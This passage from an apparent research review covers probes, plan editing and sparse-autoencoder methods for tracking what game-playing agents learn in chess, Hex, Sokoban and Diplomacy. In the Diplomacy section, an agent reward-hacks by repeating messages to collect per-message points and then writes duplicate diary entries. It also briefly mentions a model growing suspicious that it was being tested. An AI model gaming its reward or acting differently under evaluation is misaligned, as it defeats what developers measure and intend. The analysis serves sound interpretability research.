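| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper prints +6 for the fourth grandmaster, which does not match its counts. Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

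The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But if scores rose on 8 concepts and fell on 2, each by at least one whole puzzle, the standard error should be at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be more than chance, but the evidence would be much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

The cause of the gain is harder to identify. Each grandmaster had only four puzzles per concept in each phase, and the later ones may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also point out that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, although they think players of this calibre do so anyway. They used random positions to control for this kind of effect when they taught checkpoints, but did not control for it when they taught people. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions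 to unrelated positions would have helped to identify the cause. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further, to attack a knight, and retreated it to that same square only after Black had pushed a pawn to drive it away. The pawn move justifies the apparent waste of time because it weakens the shelter of Black's king. A few moves later, White can safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points by the usual count. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose the game. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved 2 of 4 puzzles, up from 0 of 4, and described an idea from another puzzle for the concept as useful but "not natural".

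Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but acknowledge that this description may be incomplete. They also built a graph linking the new vectors to labelled concepts, in which this concept is connected to Stockfish's measure of space.

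## Whether encoded concepts show in play: Hex and Sokoban

A concept probe can find information in a network that the agent never acts on. Two studies therefore tested both what agents did and what their networks encoded, and repeated the tests at many checkpoints. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, 2022) built positions in the board game Hex that an agent can win only by using a particular concept. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) read an agent's plans for solving Sokoban puzzles from its network, then edited those plans to see whether the agent would follow the changes.

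### Hex and its nine concepts

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to build an unbroken chain from top to bottom, and White from left to right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and the game cannot end in a draw. The agent in the study is a small version of AlphaZero that plays on a 9 by 9 board. As Black, it won 92 per cent of its games against MoHex, a strong Hex program.

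Lovering and colleagues took nine concepts from guides for human Hex players. Seven are patterns that help one side connect its pieces or stop the other from connecting. The other two are types of cells where nobody should play. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already.

The simplest pattern is the bridge, two pieces of one colour that do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. White cannot separate two black pieces joined this way, because if White plays in one of the cells, Black can play in the other. The researchers call a concept short-term when using it is enough to win the game, as when a bridge is the last gap in a chain across the board. The same bridge in the middle of an open board is a long-term concept.

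### Two tests for the bridge

To test whether the agent can use a bridge, the researchers construct a position in five steps:

1. They put the two black pieces at a random place on the board, with A and B empty.
2. They connect the pieces to Black's edges, so that the bridge is the only gap in Black's chain.
3. They extend White's chains up to the gap, so that White wins if Black fails to close it.
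4. They add a few random pieces to make the position legal.
5. They play A for White. The agent passes if it replies at B.

The researchers made 100 such boards for each concept. The third step is necessary because AlphaZero earns the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one. In one position that the agent had virtually won, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. If White were not about to win, the agent could play elsewhere and close the bridge later, and it would look as if it did not understand bridges. Pass rates were lower when the researchers left White's chains unconnected.

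The matching concept probe reads one layer and has to sort about 2,500 boards, some with a bridge and some with the same pieces scattered at random. As a control, the researchers scramble the boards by moving the contents of each cell to another cell, according to a fixed random rule. Scrambling loses no information, but neighbouring cells are no longer next to each other, so the pattern means nothing in Hex. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

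$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real boards} - \text{accuracy on scrambled boards}$$

A probe that was right on 90 per cent of real boards and 65 per cent of scrambled ones would have a selectivity of 25 points. This measure can be too strict for two of the concepts, both of which are ladders (races along the edge of the board). Ladders can occur in relatively few places, so probes detect them easily even on scrambled boards. Their selectivity is therefore low, although the agent uses them well.

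### Search finds the bridge before the network encodes it

AlphaZero's search often settles on a different move from the one its network favours. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (1 or −1), $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $p_a$ is the probability the network gives move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is that move's probability after the search. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search, so training makes the network imitate the search.

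Lovering and colleagues ran both kinds of test on about 20 checkpoints. The agent began to pass the behavioural tests about halfway through training, and it passed those for the bridge reliably after about 60 per cent of training. The full agent, which uses search, improved before the network did when choosing moves alone. The researchers also recorded when the result on each test first rose 5 per cent above its starting level. Behaviour improved first and probe accuracy later, and both levelled off near the end of training. They conclude that the agent first finds a concept through search and the network then learns it.

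However, the behavioural test may not measure knowledge of bridges specifically. In the test position, B completes Black's chain, so a search can find it by trying moves. The paper acknowledges that all its tests of helpful patterns could measure one skill, stopping an opponent who is about to win. It notes that pass rates differed between concepts, but the differences were small. Search alone cannot fully explain the results, because the agent had the same search program from the start and still failed most of the tests for half of its training. The search must also have depended on improvements in the network, perhaps better predictions of who was winning.

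The correct move began to stand out from the alternatives well before the agent reliably chose it. The researchers suspected that the network was first learning which cells are neighbours, since it receives the board as a plain list and must learn its geometry. To check, they compared the first layer's weights for each pair of cells. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always true neighbours, but this pattern also began to form only after behaviour had started to improve. The cause of the early signal is still unknown.

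The order of events is also imprecise. A 5 per cent rise in pass rate and a 5 per cent rise in probe accuracy are not equal amounts of learning, and with 20 checkpoints, each interval covers a twentieth of the run.

At the end of training, the agent still wasted moves on dead and captured cells in 25 per cent of the tests, and the probes for these concepts were also weaker. But a wasted move does not change the result of a game that is already won, so the agent had little reason to learn these concepts or act on them.

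By the end of training, probes detect short-term concepts best in the last layers and long-term concepts best in the middle ones. Smaller networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern, and Lovering and colleagues see a similar one in the chess results. They suggest that short-term concepts may be encoded near the output because they determine the next move, or because they depend on the whole board and so need more layers to compute. They test neither idea. Either way, probing only the last layer would underestimate what the network encodes about long-term concepts.

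### Reading a Sokoban plan square by square

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable. A good player therefore has to plan ahead. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that has no search program and no built-in model of the game, so any planning has to happen inside its network.

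The network has three layers, each with the same 8 by 8 layout as the puzzle and 32 activations for every square. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and it keeps its activations from one move to the next. After training on 250 million moves, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of puzzles it had never seen.

The researchers guessed that the agent would plan in terms of individual squares, and defined two concepts:

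- **Agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept takes the value up, down, left, right or never. These concepts describe the agent's own future behaviour, unlike a bridge in Hex, so the researchers can label a square only after the agent has finished the puzzle.

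The main probes see only the 32 activations at one square, and have just 160 adjustable weights. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, the researchers replace plain accuracy with an F1 score, which they calculate for each of the five answers and then average:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and $R$ is the share of true "up" squares that it finds. For upward pushes, the probe on the second layer had $P = 0.905$ and $R = 0.920$, so its F1 was 0.91. Its average F1 over all five answers for box pushes was 0.93, compared with 0.25 for a probe on the raw picture of the puzzle, which almost always answered "never".

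Drawn as arrows on the puzzle, the decoded directions usually joined into paths from boxes to targets. While the agent was deciding, these paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plan became a better prediction of what it later did.

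### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them, with the kind of amplification that Schut and colleagues used in chess. They added the probe's weights $w_k$ for an answer $k$ to the activations $g$ at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The Sokoban experiment used 200 puzzles in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. Each edit added the probe's weights for "never" at squares on the short route and its weights for a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The control edits used random weights of similar size.

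| Edited layer | Walking the long path: probe weights | Random weights | Pushing the long way: probe weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked better than the random ones at every layer. But even the random edits sent the agent down the long path about 30 per cent of the time, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the network. The rates also varied widely from one set of random weights to another. The clearest result for boxes is in the third layer.

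Another experiment makes disturbance a less likely explanation. In 200 further puzzles, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing it onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks the way to another box. Without intervention, the agent solved none of these puzzles. When the researchers edited its plan so that it would enter the corridor or push the first box aside, it solved puzzles it had previously failed. Disturbing the network might well make the agent take a detour, but would be unlikely to help it solve a puzzle.

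Edits can also fail when the agent does use the information. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a separate agent of the same design and edited its plans in difficult standard puzzles. Editing box directions changed the agent's moves as intended 49.3 per cent of the time, but editing its own walking directions did so only 7.1 per cent of the time. The probe for walking directions was still fairly accurate, with an F1 of 0.72. The low success rate alone therefore doesn't show that the agent hardly uses its walking plan.

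Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) suggest otherwise in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network. They found individual channels (maps with one activation per square) that encode the planned moves. By a more lenient measure, editing the walking channels worked 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the earlier probe. The probe had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The walking channels also affect the agent's moves only when it isn't pushing a box, and the researchers had not excluded the moments when it was. So although a successful edit shows that a representation affects behaviour, a failed one may only mean that the probe was imprecise or that the edit was made at the wrong moment.

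### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. They fitted new probes at each checkpoint because the labels depend on the agent's future moves, which change as it learns. As a behavioural sign of planning, they also measured how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles the agent solved when it had to stand still for the first five steps. Waiting should help only if the agent uses the time to plan rather than merely reacting to the board.

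The two measures rose together. Most of the improvement in the probes came early in training, and the checkpoints with accurate probes were the ones that benefited from waiting. An appendix reports that the checkpoints whose decoded plans improved most during the five steps also tended to solve more extra puzzles. This fits the idea that the agent used the time to work on the plan that the probes decoded.

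The correlation is weaker evidence than the edits, since many things improve early in training and would correlate with each other. Part of the rise in probe scores may simply reflect steadier behaviour, because an agent that wanders about early in training is hard to predict, even from a perfect reading of its network. Editing the plans at early checkpoints would show whether the agent already followed them, but the researchers edited only trained agents.

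The 2025 study gives a more exact date for one part of the planning mechanism. When two routes for a box compete, connections between the channels strengthen the leading direction and suppress the others. The researchers tracked the average weight $s$ that connects each direction to itself and the average weight $c$ that connects it to other directions, and combined them as

$$\frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

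The result went from about −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million training steps, less than 1 per cent of the 2-billion-step run. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a rapid phase transition, but the formula makes the change look more abrupt than it was. It equals 1 whenever $s$ is positive and $c$ is negative, so values of 0.5 and −0.2 give the same result as 0.01 and −0.01. The connections had the right signs by 19 million steps but kept strengthening long afterwards.

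In the same network, most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps. The mechanism therefore seems to have formed before or during the change in behaviour.

### Why the order differs

In Hex, the full agent passed the tests before probes could read the concepts, whereas in Sokoban probe accuracy and behaviour improved at about the same time. The most likely reason is that the Hex agent can find a good move by searching, even if its network encodes nothing about the pattern, and the network learns the pattern later by copying the search. The Sokoban agent has only its network to plan with, so it cannot plan until the network can represent a plan.

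The studies do not prove this explanation, because they measured different things. A Hex test requires the right reply in one position, while the Sokoban test measures the benefit of waiting over many puzzles. The fairest comparison would test whether the Hex network's own choice of move, without search, improves before or after the probes do.

### What one kind of test would miss

A Hex team that had only the probes would date the agent's grasp of bridges too late, because the agent would already have been closing them in games. The team might also conclude from the low selectivity for ladders that the agent had barely learned them. With only the behavioural tests, the team would probably credit the network with a skill that still depended on search. If it then ran a mid-training checkpoint without search to save computing time, the agent could start to lose positions that it had passed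 in testing.

A Sokoban team with only the probes could not tell whether the agent follows the plan they detect or whether that plan is a by-product of some other process. With only the waiting test, the team would know that extra time helps but not what the agent does with it. It could also mistake a later decline in the benefit of waiting for a loss of planning. Taufeeque and colleagues found that after about 200 million steps, this benefit slowly declined on medium-difficulty puzzles but held steady on hard ones, yet edits to the trained network's plan still changed what it did. The researchers speculate that the agent had learned to decide for itself when to take extra time.

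The agent did this unexpectedly, by "pacing", walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a puzzle. At those moments, the decoded plan was worse than usual, and it then improved about 60 per cent faster than at comparable moments without pacing. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. A behavioural measure of wasted steps would have counted the pacing as inefficiency, but the probe for box directions helped to show that it gave the agent time to plan.

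### Plans that nobody had specified

Neither study could have detected a concept missing from its list. If the Hex agent had learned a new way of connecting pieces, Lovering and colleagues would have had no labelled boards for a probe and no expected reply for a behavioural test. They say their techniques apply only to known concepts.

Bush and colleagues also began with a guess, but they could find out if a guess was wrong. They tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten actions, using probes with 64 times as many weights. These did only slightly better than probes on the raw picture, so they rejected the idea. By watching the decoded arrows grow, they also noticed that the agent plans from both ends, which they had not labelled or probed for.

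In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the probes found little evidence for the researchers' original guess that the agent encoded its approach directions for the rest of the game. A team that stopped there might have concluded that the agent did not plan. After some experimenting, the researchers had more success probing for approach directions over just the next 16 steps. They think even these are only a correlate of the real plan, which often seems to be a path to a particular target, such as a pill or a ghost the agent can eat.

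*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* avoided much of this guesswork by examining all 96 channels in the Sokoban network by hand. It found separate channels for the near and the distant future, which let the network store two plans for the same square, such as one box going right first and another going down later. Bush and colleagues' box concept covers only the *next* push from each square, so it has no label for the second plan. Inspection by hand still left 21 channels unexplained, and it would be much harder in a larger network.

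Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without showing them the findings of Bush and colleagues. On average, their system recovered 8.3 of the 11 findings. The underlying models may have seen the original paper in training, since it was public, but they still missed that the agent plans from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered between 6 and 19 per cent of the findings, and their records suggest that choosing unsuitable things to probe for at the start held them back.

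## Language-model agents learning Diplomacy

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play the board game Diplomacy and used software to search the transcripts for anything that changed during training. They then tested whether the software's findings were true and whether people could use them. Unlike the Hex and Sokoban researchers, they didn't have to name a concept before looking for it. The clustering in Capture the Flag had a similar aim, but it produced groups of clips that people had to name, whereas this method produces hypotheses in plain English.

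### The game and the two training runs

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one great power in the Europe of 1901 and compete for territory. All armies and fleets are equally strong, so an attack on a defended place needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Everyone writes orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. In the full-press version, players exchange messages before they move, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes software that an overlapping team, Duffy, Paech and colleagues, had already built to let ordinary language models play this version without special training.

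The agent plays France and acts through tool calls, which are written commands for sending a message, writing in a private diary, submitting orders or ending a phase of the game. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the agent play a group of games from the same start and reinforces what the agent did in the games that scored above the group's average.

The researchers compared a run in which the agent kept improving with one in which it stopped improving. They took 36 transcripts from each of the first 25 batches (rounds of games) in each run, for a total of 1,800. Each transcript has around 50,000 tokens (pieces of words), so the whole set has about 90 million. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take roughly 4,500 hours.

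### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's activations are hard to read because a single one usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites them as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. If $x$ is the list of activations at one layer, it computes

$$z = S(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

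Here $S$ sets all but the strongest values to zero, $z$ is the list of features, and $\hat x$ is an approximation of $x$ rebuilt from those features. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping few features active.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and their values at the word "Emperor" are (1.9, 0.8). One feature is active at royal titles and has the direction (1.0, 0.2). Another is active at threats and has the direction (0.1, 1.0). Multiplying the first direction by 1.8 and the second by 0.4, then adding the results, gives (1.84, 0.76). This is close to the original activations, and all other features can stay at zero. The autoencoder in the Diplomacy study turns 5,376 activations into about 262,000 features.

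Yan and colleagues took these features from a separate model, not from the agent. They gave the transcripts to Google's Gemma 3, which has 27 billion weights, and decomposed its activations as it processed the text. Gemma never changes, so a feature means the same thing in batch 1 and batch 25. However, this method can find only what the agent wrote down.

### From 262,000 features to a few hypotheses

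The researchers kept only the agent's own words, added up each feature's activation over a whole game, and measured how well the total tracked the batch number. They used several measures, including Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a feature's totals in five successive batches are 2, 3, 1, 8 and 20, their ranks are 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5. The squared differences from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 add up to 6, and $\rho$ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

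Ranking behaviours by this measure would miss one that spread until the middle of training and then faded symmetrically, because its correlation would be about zero. Teammate following in Capture the Flag rose and fell in roughly this way.

A language model then read text where each selected feature was active, described the pattern, and rated it from 1 to 5 for qualities such as coherence and interestingness. The researchers usually dropped features that scored below 3 for interestingness. In the last step, called Meta-Autointerp, a language model grouped the remaining features by theme and wrote a hypothesis for each group. One group combined four features connected with Napoleon. Activations of features for empire and royal titles rose sharply at step 13, as the agent began to negotiate like an emperor.

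Probably no one would have put Napoleon on a list of behaviours to test for, but the researchers' expectations still influenced the scoring through the instructions. These reserved the top interestingness score for environment bugs, failures and significant learned behaviour, and gave the lowest to punctuation and formatting.

### Summaries of summaries

The second method used language-model summaries instead of an autoencoder. A language model condensed each transcript to about 10,000 tokens, quoting the agent's messages and diary entries exactly. It then condensed the 36 summaries from each batch into one. The last step was a prompt for 10 to 20 hypotheses about how behaviour changed from batch to batch.

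The summaries cover whole games, so they led to broad hypotheses, for example that the agent increasingly targeted Germany or was eliminated early less often. The autoencoder picked up details of wording that the summaries mostly left out, such as ultimatums, formal treaty language, switches into French or Italian, and garbled text.

The summariser was less open-ended than it looks, because its final prompt included a sample answer called "Increasing Aggression", about a defiant tone, ultimatums and rejected demands. One of its hypotheses, "Increasing Diplomatic Aggression", is about the same three things. The researchers may have written the sample after seeing this behaviour in earlier results, but in that case the summariser did not discover it.

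### How 90 per cent of the grouped features passed

To validate a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues showed three language models pairs of 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late. The models judged which excerpt came later, with and without the hypothesis as a hint. The gain in accuracy from the hint is called the uplift. They tested it with McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the hint changed whether the answer was right. For example, if a hint corrects 12 answers out of 50 and spoils 3, the uplift is 18 percentage points. A useless hint would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5 per cent of the time, so this result would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

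By this test, 90 per cent of the grouped features gave a significant uplift, compared with 45 per cent of single features and 21 per cent of the summariser's hypotheses. Combining features from five autoencoders and three versions of the text raised the share from 90 to only 94 per cent.

The way the researchers chose the excerpts makes the 90 per cent less impressive. In the main test, they took one excerpt from places where the feature was strongly active and chose the other at random. Even if ultimatums were equally common throughout training, a judge who had been told that they increase could easily pick out a late excerpt chosen for its ultimatum when it was paired with a random early one.

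The team repeated the test with both excerpts chosen at random. The average uplift fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 points for features, and did not fall for the summariser's hypotheses. This is reassuring, although the published comparison doesn't include a separate figure for grouped features. The researchers also checked features by counting related keywords in the transcripts, and the counts agreed well with the activations.

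The judges agreed substantially when given a hint but hardly more than chance without one, and the researchers take the agreement with a hint as a reason to pool their answers. But three judges who nearly always agree about a pair provide little more evidence than one. If the test counted their answers separately, it made the results look more certain than they were.

### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

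The most surprising discovery came from a case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The agent received 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases, and the researchers saw from one feature that it had begun to send the same message repeatedly. This did not surprise them, since repetition is an easy way to collect points. While looking through these cases by hand, they noticed that the agent had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

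Two features, one for each kind of duplicate, rose together during training, and a simple search for repeated text confirmed both. Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that bring no reward. This is plausible, but the agent may instead have become more repetitive in general for some other reason. Retraining it without the reward for messages would test this, but the paper describes no such run.

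The discovery took both software and people. The autoencoder pointed to duplicate messages, which the researchers could have predicted from the reward rule. That led someone to read the transcripts and find duplicate diary entries, which the researchers had not predicted. A fixed suite might well have counted duplicate messages, but counting duplicate diary entries would have seemed pointless.

Features also helped to explain why the other run failed. The two runs earned similar rewards until batch 9, but from batch 6 a classifier using 20 features could distinguish their transcripts with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.8. Most of the signal came from a single feature for correct use of the tool that ends a phase. Only the successful agent had learned to use that tool correctly.

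The researchers present this as an early warning. There were only two runs, and they differed before their rewards did. But any two runs will differ in many harmless ways, and the researchers already knew which one had failed when they looked for the cause. A count of successful calls to that tool would probably have given the same warning, though someone would have had to think of counting them.

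### Adding the findings to an untrained agent's prompt

If the hypotheses describe good play, an agent that follows them should do better. To test this, the researchers had Qwen3, a language model with no training in this environment, play France either with its standard instructions or with ten behaviours added to them, each illustrated by three examples. The average score rose 14.2 per cent with the added behaviours, from 38.20 to 43.65.

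The evidence for this gain is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The paper describes ten games in each condition and reports $t = 2.91$ with $p = 0.006$. The test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, and the reported standard deviations are 8.06 with the added advice and 2.24 without it. For ten games each, this gives

$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{8.06^2/10 + 2.24^2/10}} \approx 2.06$$

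and a $p$ of slightly more than 0.05. The published value fits 20 games in each condition. Either the number of games or the test result is therefore wrong.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. The paper attributes all ten behaviours to the grouped features, but two of them, a focus on Germany and calculated risk-taking, match the summariser's hypotheses. The added text also contained 30 sample passages, which could have helped regardless of their headings. Some don't fit their headings, such as a public message to all the other powers that is given as an example of private reflection on manipulation. A control prompt with 30 random passages would show whether the hypotheses themselves mattered.

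### What the developers thought of the hypotheses

In the first of two user studies, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They scored each hypothesis 0 or 1 for helpfulness (whether it helped them understand how the agent changed and was worth exploring) and 0 or 1 for interpretability (whether its meaning was clear enough to apply to new examples).

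| Source | Hypotheses | Helpfulness | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 14 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Grouped features | 20 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Single features | 20 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The three developers preferred the summariser's hypotheses, which had done worst in the automated test. This is a small panel, but developers like them would use such a tool. If we had only their ratings, both the summaries and the grouped features would seem successful.

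### What happened when people used them

In the second study, 32 volunteers did the same task as the language-model judges, choosing the later excerpt in each pair. Each person judged five pairs without help, then judged the same pairs with a hypothesis for each. The study covered 18 hypotheses, 12 from features and 6 from the summariser. Eight raised accuracy and ten lowered it. The table gives some of the results.

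| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to spheres of influence increase | features | 100% | +52 |
| Focus on Germany increases | summariser | 89% | +41 |
| Imperial role-play increases | features | 83% | +35 |
| Ultimatums increase | features | 80% | +32 |
| Explicit exchanges of favours increase | features | 46% | −2 |
| Diplomatic aggression increases | summariser | 33% | −15 |
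| Tool and environment errors decrease | features | 25% | −23 |
| Diplomatic deception increases | summariser | 25% | −23 |
| Diplomacy in foreign languages increases | features | 20% | −28 |
| Early elimination decreases | summariser | 20% | −28 |
| Trouble with the order tool decreases | summariser | 0% | −48 |

The average change over all 18 hypotheses was less than one percentage point, so as a whole they made no difference. Seven of the 12 from features helped, but only one of the six from the summariser did, even though the developers had rated that source highest.

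Results for single hypotheses are much less certain. The volunteers gave 277 answers. If about half were given without help, each hypothesis received around eight, so a single answer moves its accuracy by about 12 points. The baseline also appears to be the average for all pairs, rather than the volunteers' earlier answers to the same pairs, since subtracting the change from the accuracy gives about 48 per cent in every row. A hypothesis that happened to get easy pairs would then look useful even if it did not help.

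The lowest scores came from the only three of the 18 hypotheses that concern a behaviour that decreases. People using them were right 0, 20 and 25 per cent of the time. Volunteers without help scored close to chance, so a merely useless hint should have left them near 50 per cent. Perhaps people saw the behaviour in one excerpt and chose that excerpt as the later one, overlooking the word "decreases". If so, clearer wording might make these hypotheses useful.

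### Why significant hypotheses did not help

A statistically significant difference is probably real, but readers may not be able to see it in two short pieces of text. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that are easily confused in a single score. The frequency of a hypothesis is the share of response pairs in which the behaviour appears, and its accuracy is how often the behaviour identifies the correct model when it does appear.

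They tested this on a model that had learned from examples to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the model gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent. Someone who knew the hypothesis and had to tell the models apart from one random pair would be certain in 3.4 per cent of cases and guess in the rest, and so would be right

$$0.034 + 0.966 \times 0.5 \approx 51.7\%$$

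of the time. The difference is real and important, and with enough pairs it would be highly significant, but it hardly helps with any single pair.

Several of the Diplomacy hypotheses were hard to judge from 250-token excerpts. Yan and colleagues report that some of the pairs for foreign-language diplomacy contained no foreign language. Early elimination is a fact about a whole game. The researchers suspect that short excerpts hurt the summariser's hypotheses most, because these describe broad patterns, and that people would do better with more and longer excerpts.

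Precise wording may matter too. People were right 80 per cent of the time with "Ultimatums" but 33 per cent of the time with "Diplomatic aggression", although the two overlap heavily and the second mentions ultimatums. An ultimatum is easy to recognise, whereas almost any message in a war game can seem aggressive. With so few answers, though, part of this gap could be luck.

The task is also an odd measure of usefulness, since developers don't need to guess when in training an excerpt was produced. They need to know what to look at next, and the feature for duplicate messages helped with that by leading someone to the diaries. Neither user study measured how often a hypothesis leads to a discovery like that. But the second study showed that a hypothesis can sound sensible to experts and pass a test with language-model judges without helping people recognise the behaviour.

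### Other comparisons of checkpoints

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the trained model itself. They followed a model with 1.5 billion weights through 13 checkpoints as it learned to solve mathematics problems. They trained a single autoencoder on activations pooled from the original model and all the checkpoints, because separately trained autoencoders would number their features differently.

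Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the start of a new step, while those that weakened included features for the objects and units in the problems. When the researchers added the directions of the stronger features to the original model's activations, the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, about the same as after training (17.5 per cent). The share that was correct in any format changed much less. Early training had therefore mainly taught the model to present answers it could already find. Much longer training also improved the model's mathematics, raising the share correct in any format from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

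Someone who tracked only the strict score would have thought the model was quickly getting better at mathematics. The researchers rank features by the difference between the original model and the final checkpoint, so they would again miss a feature that rose and fell back unless they examined the checkpoints in between.

Language models can also propose differences between models directly from text. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after a deliberate change. They showed one language model about 20 pairs of responses to related prompts, and it wrote a hypothesis about how the two models differed. Another language model used the hypothesis to tell the two models apart on prompts not used to write it. The researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they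 tested.

In one case, the researchers changed ten facts stored in a model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard yes-or-no test showed almost no effect. On prompts from the same test, the new method validated an average of 41 out of 135 hypotheses. Across all its prompts, it found that the edited model often drifted unprompted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. For another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, the method validated none of the 135 hypotheses. This makes it less likely that the method invents differences, although on a different set of prompts it found that this model gave vaguer and less accurate answers.

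The results of such a search depend on the prompts. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model that some of them had earlier helped train to assume its user was a woman. Neither a method based on language models nor one based on an autoencoder detected this from 1,000 ordinary prompts, because the assumption never appeared openly in the answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's activations might have revealed it. The Diplomacy method would have the same difficulty detecting a plan that the agent never put into words.

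Developers have begun to use activations to track new behaviours across training. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers used one autoencoder to compare an early snapshot of the model with the final one. Several of the features that grew most on misbehaviour tests concerned fake or fictional content, a sign that the model increasingly suspected it was being tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that it is uncertain how faithfully sparse features represent what a network computes.

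## What decides whether a fixed suite registers an unforeseen strategy

The Diplomacy researchers found the duplicate diary entries only because a feature for something else led them to read the transcripts. The table compares this case with the other seven.

| Case | Instruments | Checkpoints tested | Foreseen | Not foreseen | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | object statistics, transfer tests | 6 | forts, ramp use, ramp defence | box surfing, surf defence | people watching play; a count of locked boxes also registers surf defence |
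| XLand | hand-made tasks, tournament | 2 on the tasks, 13 in the tournament | conflict avoidance, some kind of tool use | throwing slabs about and freezing one as a ramp | people watching episodes |
| Adaptive Agent | 58 probe tasks | 1 | learning hidden rules, dividing work | a preference for black cubes or for the left | unequal scores on two tasks that differ only in the target |
| Football | match statistics, passing test, concept probes | 16 | the move from ball chasing to coordinated play | early kicks away from the teammate | a test score below chance |
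| Capture the Flag | concept probes, clustering | several | knowledge of flags, bases and teammates | teammate following, which came and went | clusters, which people then named |
| Chess | concept probes, opening moves | up to 1,000 | material, king safety and other named concepts | the network's allowance for captures in progress | people examining a probe's worst errors |
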